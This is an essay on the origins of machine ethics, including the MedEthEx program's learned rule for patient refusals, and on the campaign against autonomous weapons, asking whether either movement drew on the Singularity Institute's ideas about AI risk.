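Joy wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, thought it would be more realistic to teach machines how to behave. They helped found machine ethics, which sounds a lot like friendly AI, and held the field's first symposium in 2005. The Singularity Institute was already five years old by then, so dates alone can't show that the Andersons reached their concern independently.

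Machine ethicists worry that machines without moral judgment will act unsupervised in situations that call for it, even if the machines aren't superintelligent. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that computers were already approving credit card transactions and allocating resources in hospitals, and that most machines making harmful decisions couldn't take the harm into account. A hospital program can be dangerous because it is so limited, whereas the danger of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer comes from its capability.

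### From Asimov's laws to a moral Turing test

The science writer Mitchell Waldrop used the term "machine ethics" in 1987, four years before the Extropians list opened. He thought people would have to examine their own ideas of right and wrong to explain them to a machine, which has no knowledge of people.

In May 1991 James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, asked a workshop in Florida what instructions people should give to robots that move around freely. *Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991) began with Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, under which a robot may not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Gips rejected these as "laws for slaves". He wanted robots to behave like ethical people, so he went through the main ethical theories to see which a programmer could use.

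Some theories judge an action only by its results. A robot following one of them would predict the outcome of each possible action and calculate

Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is how well person *i* fares and wᵢ is how much that person counts. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everybody else 0, while a utilitarian weights everyone equally. Gips doubted that anyone could predict and measure happiness well enough to use this formula. He had more hope for lists of moral rules, although rules can conflict. One common answer is to treat the rules as prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that a stronger duty can override. The Andersons later took the same approach.

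Gips was more excited than worried. He imagined a government releasing thousands of saintly robots to help people, and asked only in passing whether anyone would like the consequences. He cited philosophers, Asimov and two other papers from the workshop, but not Wiener, Good or anyone in transhumanist circles. His paper is an independent starting point for machine ethics, but it expresses little concern about AI risk.

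In 1993 the Australian consultant Roger Clarke published the first part of a long analysis of Asimov's laws. Susan Anderson later credited it with exposing the laws' inconsistencies and ambiguities. Clarke also noted that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how software agents could obey something like the first law. Asimov was therefore a common source for robot engineers, machine ethicists and de Garis, who thought a self-improving machine would change the laws.

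The philosopher Colin Allen came to machine ethics when an AI journal asked him for an article. He had mostly worked on animal minds but had taken graduate courses in AI. According to Allen, a leading AI researcher had recently listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make machines behave ethically. Allen chose that topic and recruited an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner. They wanted to know whether a computer could actually calculate what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires.

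In their 2000 article, Allen, Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of Alan Turing's test for intelligence, in which judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine did in the same dilemma. The machine fails if judges pick it as the less moral of the two significantly more often than they pick the person. They admitted that this is a low standard, because people often behave badly.

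Allen told this story ten years later and didn't name the researcher who wrote the list. But the article came out the year the Singularity Institute opened, so he must have received the invitation before the institute had done any work that could have influenced him.

### The 2005 symposium

According to *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview with the Andersons (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the couple first thought of machine ethics at the turn of the century, when most people considered the subject science fiction. Michael Anderson said they had deliberately kept to immediate, practical problems, hoping to convince skeptics that machine ethics was needed.

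They published a first paper in 2004 and organized the symposium the next year with the computer scientist Chris Armen, according to the records of AAAI (2005), the main American association for AI. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, paid for part of their research. The symposium's proceedings contain 19 papers. AAAI lists titles on a household robot guided by utilitarianism, Asimov's laws, and proving mathematically that a robot will do only what its rules permit.

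Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) to the symposium. The paper called for a political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. The organizers rejected it but offered him a poster and a short abstract. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that nearly all the papers about implementing ethics relied on logic and ignored learning. He also knew of another rejected paper, by a well-known writer on AI ethics, about what intelligent machines would do to society.

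Hibbard had reason to be annoyed, so his opinion of the reviewers is weak evidence. But his account of what the symposium left out agrees with the one Michael Anderson, a machine ethicist, gave 16 years later. The machine ethicists had heard of superintelligence by 2005 and chose to work on other problems.

Hibbard noticed one exception, a paper called "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us", in which the logician Selmer Bringsjord discussed Joy's essay only to rebut it.

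In the summer of 2006 the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on machine ethics, which the Andersons edited. The table of contents on researchr, a bibliography site, lists several authors writing on subjects that match papers from the symposium. The issue opens with *Why Machine Ethics?* by Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), followed by an article by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth.

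Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has moral consequences. His standard example, as Wallach retells it, was the robots that replaced human jockeys in Arab camel races and so affected the jockeys' livelihood and safety. An implicit ethical agent, such as an autopilot or a cash machine, is safe because its designers built the right behavior in. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons from them to decide what to do. A full ethical agent would also have whatever else makes an adult human responsible, perhaps consciousness and free will.

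Most machine ethicists wanted to build the third kind. The Andersons argued that such a machine could justify its actions by pointing to a principle and apply that principle to situations nobody had planned for.

### How MedEthEx works

The Andersons first wrote Jeremy, a program named after Bentham that adds up expected pleasure and displeasure. They weren't satisfied with it because this kind of arithmetic can favor killing one person to save five. A later program, MedEthEx, weighs several duties against each other. It deals with a single medical dilemma, whether a health worker should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a treatment the worker recommended or try again to change the patient's mind.

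Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, chose this dilemma partly because medical ethicists agree more than ethicists in other fields do. The dilemma involves the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. The user scores both actions on each duty from -2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction).

The autonomy scores have a narrower range, because nobody is proposing to force treatment on the patient. Trying again always gets -1. Accepting the patient's decision gets +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, for example because the patient has false information or is depressed. Three possible levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases.

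Ethicists supplied the right answer for four of them. The scores in the table are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, +2, -1 | -2, -2, +2 | Accept |
| A man with a virus refuses medicine that would only ease his symptoms, because of a false rumor | 0, +1, -1 | 0, -1, +1 | Accept |
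| A man refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he wrongly believes he has no cancer | +1, +1, -1 | -1, -1, +1 | Try again |
| A man refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, and his doctor thinks depression is the reason | 0, +2, -1 | 0, -2, +1 | Try again |

MedEthEx learns from these by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for general logical rules that fit a set of examples. It swaps the two actions in each case to get four examples of a wrong answer. It starts with the rule that every action is better than every other, then adds conditions until the rule covers all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

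To compare two actions, the program subtracts the second action's scores from the first's. Call the differences *h* for harm, *b* for benefit and *a* for autonomy. MedEthEx learned that the first action is better if at least one of these lines is true:

1. *a* ≥ 3
2. *h* ≥ -1, *b* ≥ -3 and *a* ≥ -1
3. *h* ≥ 1 and *a* ≥ -2
4. *b* ≥ 3 and *a* ≥ -2

Suppose that the man who needs the antibiotic refuses it because of a false rumor and not because of his religion. This case wasn't one of the four. Trying again still scores +2, +2, -1, but accepting now scores -2, -2, +1, because his decision is no longer fully autonomous. Comparing trying again with accepting gives

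*h* = 2 - (-2) = 4, *b* = 2 - (-2) = 4, *a* = -1 - 1 = -2

The third line is true, so trying again is better. The reverse comparison gives -4, -4 and 2, which satisfies none of the lines. In the original religious case, accepting has an advantage of 2 - (-1) = 3 on autonomy. That extra point satisfies the first line and reverses the advice, so the doctor should accept the refusal even though the man will probably die.

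Under the rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Applied to the 18 cases, the rule means accepting the refusal in 11 and challenging it in seven. The Andersons said the answers to the 14 new cases matched the ethicists' consensus, and that as far as they knew nobody had stated the principle before.

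Many of those 14 cases are easy, though. If ethicists would challenge a mistaken refusal in order to prevent some harm, they would certainly challenge one to prevent severe harm. The labels also came partly from the project's own ethicist, along with a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, so the results mostly showed that the program could extend a consistent set of opinions.

The greater difficulty is that people have to do the hardest part before the program starts. The man with the growth might be depressed, or he might have made peace with his appearance. If he has made peace with it, his decision is fully autonomous, and the right answer changes to accepting that decision. MedEthEx has no way to determine which is true, so somebody has to judge the man's state of mind and enter a number.

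The program also has no examples to learn from when ethicists disagree. It leaves out justice, the fourth standard principle of medical ethics, so it can't consider whether another patient needs the treatment more. Its rule compares only two actions, so it can't advise a doctor who is thinking of lying to the patient.

The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the greatest harm that missing a dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The harm score rises over time, and EthEl eventually reminds the patient or, if the patient keeps refusing, alerts the doctor. EthEl is closer to what machine ethicists worry about because it acts by itself, while MedEthEx only advises. But its only information about the patient's welfare is what the doctor's numbers imply.

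### *Moral Machines* and friendly AI

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and Allen published *Moral Machines* in 2009. They described a range from operational morality, where a machine's designers make all the moral decisions in advance, to functional morality, where the machine can notice moral considerations for itself. They also compared top-down methods, which start from an ethical theory, with bottom-up methods, in which a machine learns or evolves good behavior, and thought machines would eventually need both.

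People interested in friendly AI thought the book *Moral Machines* paid too little attention to the subject. Bayesian Investor's 2009 blog review, also titled *Moral Machines*, called the book complacent about the risks of superhuman AI.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), who were linked to the Singularity Institute, presented *Machine ethics and superintelligence* at a conference on computing and philosophy. They argued that machine ethicists assume that artificial agents will be no more capable than today's programs or people, and that humans will improve the designs gradually. They agreed that these assumptions describe the near future well, but said that they need not hold for machines with human-level or greater abilities.

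MedEthEx shows why the assumption matters. If its rule is wrong, a doctor can ignore the advice and the Andersons can retrain it with another example. People might not be able to do either with a machine that could outwit them.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton presented a second paper at the conference, *Which consequentialism?* (2009). It takes up a problem raised by Wallach, Allen and Smit: theories that judge actions by results differ in many ways. Intuitions conflict over how to choose among them, and a machine built to follow one version might behave very differently from a person who believes in the same principles. The paper concludes that machine ethicists would have to draw on moral psychology.

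The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was blunter, subtitling a 2013 paper "Why Machine Ethics is a Wrong Approach". In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) challenged scientists to build systems that provably keep human-friendly values even while improving themselves, a problem that four lines of logic about medical refusals wouldn't help solve.

Machine ethicists thought the friendly AI researchers' work was premature. Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, wrote that believers in the Singularity "assume a lot", above all that intelligence is fundamentally a matter of computation. He added that the optimists among them expect superhuman machines to be essentially friendly. This was roughly Yudkowsky's view in the 1990s, but by 2011 it was nearly the opposite of the Singularity Institute's position.

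Allen took the long-term prospect seriously, and his disagreement with the institute was partly about timing. He had said the year before that he was more pessimistic than people who predicted a rapid takeoff within 25 to 30 years, but that he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren weren't surrounded by robots that could do anything a person can.

Wallach and Allen answered their critics in a chapter of the book *Robot Ethics*. A LessWrong post, *Allen & Wallach on Friendly AI*, quotes their reply that "two separate groups" concerned with robot safety had formed around different expectations of progress. They thought Yudkowsky's work on stable goals would obviously be valuable to machine ethicists if it succeeded, but considered it speculative because nobody knew whether it would or what else had to come first. They said they would welcome collaboration. The person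 who posted the passage commented, "Meh. Not much to this."

### Who cited whom

The citations suggest that early machine ethicists took little or nothing from the Singularity Institute. The 11 references in Anderson and colleagues' paper on MedEthEx are to Bentham, Mill, Ross, Rawls, works on medical ethics, a textbook on inductive logic programming and the team's own publications. In a longer overview the next year, the Andersons cited Joy and Asimov, but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

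The Andersons could have read these people without citing them, but their overview also took up a question the institute cared about, and nobody familiar with the institute's work would have found their answer adequate. They asked whether a machine might start out ethical and later turn to serving itself, and replied that people probably evolved to be selfish because they had to compete, and that engineers could build machines without that tendency. This doesn't address the paperclip maximizer, which isn't selfish and destroys people only because of the goal people gave it. If the Andersons had read Bostrom's 2003 paper, they would presumably have discussed this problem.

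The network cited machine ethicists much more than they cited the network, at least from 2009. Its members needed the academic literature to publish at academic conferences, while the machine ethicists could do their work without mentioning superintelligence.

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, complicates the wide boundary. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), he cited Kurzweil and Moravec and predicted that computers would become as intelligent as people and then much more intelligent. He thought it would be useless to program them to treat humans as a special case, since a smarter machine would find a loophole or reprogram itself. He concluded that people should instead give machines a universal ethics that the machines would value too.

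Foresight Institute's *Machine Ethics / Moral Machines postscript* links to a later talk with the same title, where, at around the 27-minute mark, Wallach asks a question. The post appeared after *Moral Machines* and calls the talk a couple of years old, so Hall and Wallach probably met in 2007 or later. Wallach had published on machine ethics with Allen by 2006, so this meeting can't have given him the idea. Yampolskiy and Fox count Hall among the field's authors, so at least one machine ethicist did come from these circles. But Waldrop, Gips, Allen and the Andersons all reached the subject earlier or by separate routes.

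Joy's influence is better documented. The Andersons cited his essay as an example of the public fear that might stop AI research, and offered their field as an alternative to his remedy. Anderson, Bringsjord and the network had all read Joy by 2005, which makes him another common source. But the Andersons also pointed to household robots, self-driving cars and armed military vehicles already in development, which they didn't need Joy or Yudkowsky to notice.

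Wallach later described the difference in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. He said that machine ethicists wanted machines to take ethical considerations into account in situations their designers couldn't fully predict, while the Singularity Institute presumed a system with very high intelligence and asked how to ensure that its values matched human values.

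Keeping a self-improving machine's goals stable is a different problem from the one MedEthEx addressed, deciding when to challenge a patient's refusal, and solving one would not necessarily solve the other. Machine ethicists independently became concerned about AI risk, if that includes ordinary autonomous programs harming people because nobody is supervising them. They didn't independently discover the problem the institute was working on, and they mostly set it aside when the institute presented it to them.

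### Machine ethics and language models

Machine ethicists continued to work on explicit principles after deep learning became dominant in the rest of AI. Some researchers combined hand-written rules with inductive logic programming to guide a chatbot. In 2020, the Andersons and Edmond Awad published a way of combining ethical principles with public opinion. Awad had helped run MIT's experiment on how people in different countries think self-driving cars should choose between victims.

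Susan Anderson had opposed letting machines act alone in matters of life and death. She made an exception for driverless cars because she thought they would kill fewer people than human drivers do, and because people would choose the rules in advance.

The couple had much less confidence in deep learning. Michael Anderson said in *Towards Moral Machines* that such systems are black boxes built from unvetted data, and that it was hard to see how anyone could ever guarantee their ethical behavior. The language models of 2025 and 2026 are systems of this kind. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of text and then adjust them with examples, ratings and written guidelines. Nobody can read the rule a model actually follows the way anyone can read the four lines MedEthEx learned, even if the guidelines look like a list of duties.

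One paper at the 2005 symposium came closer to this method. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed that household robots should search the web for how most people judge an action, because most people behave ethically without having studied ethics. The Andersons suspected that users would want machines to behave better than average. Hibbard's complaint that the symposium had neglected learning also seems more justified now than it did then.

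More than a decade after *Moral Machines* was published, Wallach and Allen discussed the book on a Carnegie Council podcast, *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines?* According to the podcast's introduction, engineers and philosophers still accuse each other of not understanding their subjects. Some of the researchers who now test language models on moral dilemmas may have got the idea from the machine ethics movement. Citing *Moral Machines* would show that they knew the book, but not that the idea came from it, since anyone can get the same idea by seeing what people ask a chatbot.

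A language model that advises a patient on whether to skip a dose does EthEl's job without numbers from a doctor or a rule that anyone can check. This is close to what the machine ethicists originally worried about. The same model can also write software and carry out long tasks, so the Singularity Institute's question about what goals it has, and whether it will keep them, now applies to it too.

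## Campaigners against autonomous weapons and their founding records

The machine ethicists wanted to teach machines to make moral decisions, but the campaigners against autonomous weapons thought no machine should ever decide whether to kill somebody. The United Nations defines autonomous weapons as those that need no further human intervention once somebody has activated them, so remotely piloted drones don't count.

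The campaign also began several years after the Singularity Institute, but its founders' signed statements, lists of signatories and acknowledgments of funders help show where their concern came from.

### The roboethics meeting in Sanremo

In January 2004 the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio brought engineers, philosophers, lawyers and anthropologists together for two days in Sanremo, at the villa where Alfred Nobel spent his last years. Veruggio and Operto (2010), in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, recall that Veruggio called the subject "roboethics", a word he could not find in encyclopedias or on Google. His robotics school organized the meeting with a laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome.

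Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist, noticed that some participants had no interest in ethics, some cared about short-term questions and some about long-term ones. She used "long-term" differently from the Singularity Institute. Her example was whether robotics would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, named Joseph Rotblat, Bill Joy, and J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute as earlier contributors to the debate. Rotblat, a nuclear physicist who led the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss how to reduce the danger from weapons, had warned about thinking computers that could copy themselves. Hall falls inside the network's wide boundary, but the passage Veruggio quoted is hopeful about machines becoming people's moral superiors, so it is unlikely to have made Veruggio fear AI.

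Weapons were a minor topic at first. In 2005, Veruggio listed war alongside other problems such as unemployment, patents and people becoming addicted to robots. By about 2008, according to Fondazione Bassetti, he and other researchers wanted governments to regulate robot weapons as they had regulated atomic, biological and chemical ones.

### Noel Sharkey and the committee

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, had worked in AI for almost thirty years when he learned of military robots in early 2007. He then spent six months reading US Air Force plans, according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009). In August 2007, soon after the first armed ground robots reached Iraq, he published a column in *The Guardian*, *Robot wars are a reality*, which Almendron reposted.

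The idea of robots deciding whom to kill terrified Sharkey because he knew how little they understood. He imagined one shooting a little girl who pointed her ice cream at it because she wanted to share. A US Navy document had suggested avoiding the ethical problem by letting machines target only other machines. Sharkey replied that a robot couldn't aim at a weapon without also aiming at the person using it.

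In September 2009 he met the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow in Sheffield, with one of them joining by electronic link. *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013) reports that the four had read each other's papers and found they had the same worry. Plans for all the US armed forces had included autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, and governments weren't discussing them with each other.

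In their *Mission Statement* (2009), the four founders of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control called for talks on banning armed autonomous systems, limiting remotely piloted ones, and keeping nuclear weapons off both. The statement doesn't mention superintelligence.

A year later the committee held a workshop in Berlin, and 21 participants signed a longer statement. Ten of them worked in Germany, and most listed a university or a peace or security institute as their affiliation. None listed the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen both signed, but the committee was already a year old.

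The founders thanked the German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a British Quaker foundation, for funding the workshop. Neither funder belonged to the network. A single grant acknowledgment can't show who paid for everything, but it fits the other records.

### From the committee to the campaign

Richard Moyes, who had worked on the international bans on landmines and cluster munitions, approached the committee early on. Human Rights Watch followed in February 2012. That October, the committee and Human Rights Watch met in New York with Pugwash, Moyes's organization Article 36, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, and all six agreed to form a coalition for a treaty.

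In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published "Losing Humanity", a case against killer robots. Three days later, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons. A coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the British Parliament on 23 April 2013.

REF's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* credits Sharkey's research with providing key evidence for the Human Rights Watch report. His university wrote the case study to demonstrate his influence, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But within months of the events, Altmann and colleagues also wrote that Human Rights Watch had come to the committee.

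### The arguments for a ban

Under the laws of war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters but not civilians, prisoners or the wounded. Sharkey told DW's Global Media Forum that no camera or sensor system could make these distinctions. Many fighters wear no uniform, and a man carrying a rifle may be a farmer or may be trying to surrender.

Soldiers must also judge proportionality, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sharkey said that "there's no software that can make a robot proportional". The Andersons' medical program needed a person to type in scores for harm and benefit, whereas an autonomous weapon would have to generate its own during battle.

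The objection about telling civilians from fighters gets weaker as sensors improve. Proportionality is harder because it requires weighing civilian deaths against a military gain, such as capturing a bridge, and experienced commanders disagree about these comparisons.

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow asked who would be to blame for a robot's war crime (Sparrow, 2007). Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly, its commander couldn't have predicted this choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, and that fighting with such weapons is therefore wrong.

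Defenders of the weapons answer that the law already covers people who launch an attack with criminal intent or through criminal negligence. That deals with many cases, but not with a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon and was unlucky. The Berlin signatories wanted to close this gap by requiring that at least one person be legally accountable for every decision to use force.

Sharkey also argued from dignity, calling it "the ultimate human indignity to have a machine kill you", according to Afflictor's *In The Long Run, There Is A Lot To Worry About*. This objection would apply even to a machine that never made mistakes. It is the hardest to assess, because it isn't obvious that somebody killed by a shell fired at a map reference dies with more dignity than somebody killed by an autonomous weapon.

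The last argument concerns escalation. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who signed the Berlin statement, pointed out that rival armies would design their systems in secret, so nobody could test how the systems would react to each other until a crisis. During the Cold War, people who received false alarms sometimes chose to wait. An automated network would run its program and might fire before anyone identified the mistake. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's directive, suggested keeping people in these networks as a safeguard, but Gubrud doubted that those people would stay calm while machines reported an attack.

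The campaigners' argument closest to the network's concern is about escalation, in which both sides could lose control of a war that neither wanted. The Berlin statement ends with a warning of a "nightmare, so often foretold", in which people surrender control of war to an armed technology.

### Ronald Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He knew the ethical debate well and served on the roboethics committee that the IEEE, an international engineering society, set up in 2004.

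Soldiers sometimes commit atrocities out of fear, anger or revenge. Arkin argues that a robot has none of these feelings and doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until it is more certain of its target. With US Army funding, he designed a program he called an ethical governor, which blocks any proposed attack unless the robot's orders require it and no rule of war forbids it.

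In *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*, reposted by CounterVortex, Arkin said he wanted robots to be able "to refuse an order and explain why". He didn't expect them to be as intelligent as soldiers and compared them to dogs with specialized jobs. He claimed only that a robot might do better than a frightened 20-year-old in some situations.

Sharkey replied that a governor can apply its rules only to what the robot recognizes. A rule against attacking schoolchildren doesn't work if the robot can't tell their bus from one full of enemy soldiers. He also suspected that the army wanted to shift the blame for fatal errors onto its weapons.

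Gubrud answered that robots under human control could often do just as well. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, objected more broadly in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology). Those who claim that autonomous weapons would protect civilians assume that armies would use them much as they now use drones. If more groups used them, more often and against different targets, many more civilians could die, even if each weapon aimed better than a soldier.

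The dispute is partly about what to compare. Arkin compared a robot with a soldier in the same battle, while Russell and Gubrud compared a world with such robots to a world without them. Arkin could be right about the battle and still be wrong about total deaths.

Wallach and Allen took a position in between. They thought ethical military robots would be harder to build than their advocates admitted, and that a complete ban would be difficult to define and verify. They proposed that the US president start by issuing an order limiting what American weapons could do by themselves.

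### What Sharkey said about superintelligence

Sharkey and Arkin disagreed about weapons that would be much less intelligent than people. In 2007 Sharkey wrote that armies were about to give decisions over human life to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". Two years later he said the danger was people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not super-intelligent robots taking over.

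In a 2009 *New Scientist* interview, Sharkey called Kurzweil's and Moravec's predictions a fairy tale and questioned whether intelligence was computational. LessWrong readers discussed the interview and mostly dismissed it. Sharkey defended "Losing Humanity" in a column quoted in Robots and Avatars' *'America's mindless killer robots must be stopped' by Noel Sharkey* (2012), assuring readers that there was "not even a whiff of Skynet", the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

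Campaigners needed diplomats to take them seriously, so they had a practical reason to distance themselves from science fiction. But Sharkey's doubts about AI were also part of his argument for a ban. He feared armed robots because he thought they would remain stupid. If Yudkowsky had persuaded him that they would soon be highly intelligent, he would have lost one of his main reasons for a ban. He knew two of the network's favorite authors and rejected them, so he very likely didn't get his concern from the network.

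### Mark Gubrud and "artificial general intelligence"

Gubrud is a harder case because he had read the same authors and taken them seriously. He wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) at the University of Maryland for a Foresight Institute conference. In it, he cited Drexler, Moravec and Vinge, and used the term "artificial general intelligence" for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any industrial or military job.

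Gubrud's main fear was an arms race. He observed that people limit how fast countries can prepare for war, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent to fight. Once computers replaced them, a government could order the whole war machine into action without delay.

Nanotechnology would make the arms race much faster. Gubrud imagined tiny factories that could copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, so that a country one generation behind would have half its rival's strength. At that rate, a country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind and face 16 times as many weapons as it had. Each side would therefore want to start first.

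He also reported the argument that superhuman machines would inevitably escape human control. He found that frightening, but less so than "a technology committed to warfare and divided against itself". He described the danger of AGI in this text for a Foresight audience three years before the Singularity Institute existed, and he falls inside the network's wide boundary.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, Gubrud traced his concern further back, to 1988. That year a US Navy ship shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, partly because its crew relied too heavily on complex automated systems under time pressure. Gubrud was then an intern at the Federation of American Scientists, where he had to propose ways to control nanotechnology weapons. He recalled that one of his first ideas was to forbid machines from deciding to kill.

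He told this story almost thirty years later, and the 1997 paper doesn't confirm it. In it he proposed a treaty against weapons in space, nuclear disarmament and, eventually, a single international security system, but not a ban on killer robots. He called for that ban in a 2004 article with Altmann. His account is believable, since an airliner shot down by mistake is an obvious reason to distrust automated weapons. But he was already studying nanotechnology in 1988, two years after Drexler's book came out, so Foresight's circle may have influenced him early on. He counts as independent under the narrow and middle boundaries, but his independence is uncertain under the wide one.

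Altmann was therefore working with someone from Foresight's conferences five years before he co-founded the robot arms control committee. Together they published a proposal to ban killer robots, an arms-control measure that does not depend on a theory of superintelligence. Sharkey and Sparrow had both published their warnings by 2007, before the four founders met.

The term "artificial general intelligence" had two separate origins. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls adopting it as a book title after Shane Legg suggested it. He heard about Gubrud's paper using the term only some years later, and he and Gubrud first met at an AGI conference in 2010, although they worked near each other in Maryland. Because the term combines three ordinary words, their shared use of it is weak evidence that one borrowed it from the other.

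### Russell and the Future of Life Institute

In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed Russell to ask for his support. He sat on its Northern California committee and had worked for more than a decade on verifying the nuclear test ban treaty, so he came to the weapons issue through human rights and arms control. He was puzzled at first, then suggested a code of conduct under which computer scientists would not design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

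A year later, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he discussed autonomous weapons and the committee's proposed ban, then the risks of superintelligent systems and Bostrom's paperclip argument. He was also advising the Cambridge risk center that Jaan Tallinn had helped found.

The two movements joined publicly in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark had helped start the institute the year before. Russell counts 4,667 AI researchers among the signatories, including most of the field's leaders, and nearly 27,000 other people. The institute later paid for *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny drones murder students and politicians. In 2018 it announced a pledge against autonomous weapons, which it promoted in *Six experts explain the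 killer robots debate*.

Russell thought the campaign had made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidents. Addressing diplomats in Geneva in 2015, he described a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and because none needs a pilot, a few people could release them all at once. The attackers could choose to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or everyone in an ethnic group.

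In this scenario the machines work perfectly and do what their owners want. The weapon is terrifying, but the scenario is further from AI risk concern than Sharkey's ice cream example, in which a robot kills a child by mistake. In the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Technologies* (2015), Russell described the near-term threat as weapons "in the hands of unpleasant humans" and treated robots taking over as a separate, longer-term question.

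The alliance brought the campaign expert support and publicity. Gubrud remembered that people mostly stared at him when he first talked about banning killer robots, while *Slaughterbots* had millions of views. The Future of Life Institute gained a cause that AI researchers could support even if they thought superintelligence was nonsense. The researchers had their own interest too, since the letter warned that AI weapons could turn the public against the whole field.

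Most of the resistance to the campaigners came from governments. After his Geneva talk, Russell was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British. In 2017 the Russian ambassador angrily told him that autonomous weapons were science fiction and 25 or 30 years away. A Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu attack drone earlier that year, and according to a UN report, Kargus hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

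Campaigners were also somewhat divided over how much to ask for. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house, where they discussed banning only small ones designed to kill people. An 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles under 400 grams offered a precedent. A ban on small weapons would rule out Russell's swarms but leave armies free to build autonomous tanks and submarines. Russell thought it would be better than nothing but would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

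### The treaty talks

Countries began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) had asked for such a discussion in 2009, and Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, announced that the committee had achieved the first part of its mission.

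Moving from discussion to a treaty has been much harder because every party to the convention has to agree. In 2021, the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Transcend. A second resolution led to talks in New York in May 2025, where Asaro spoke for the committee.

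The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the meeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted governments to negotiate the treaty within a year.

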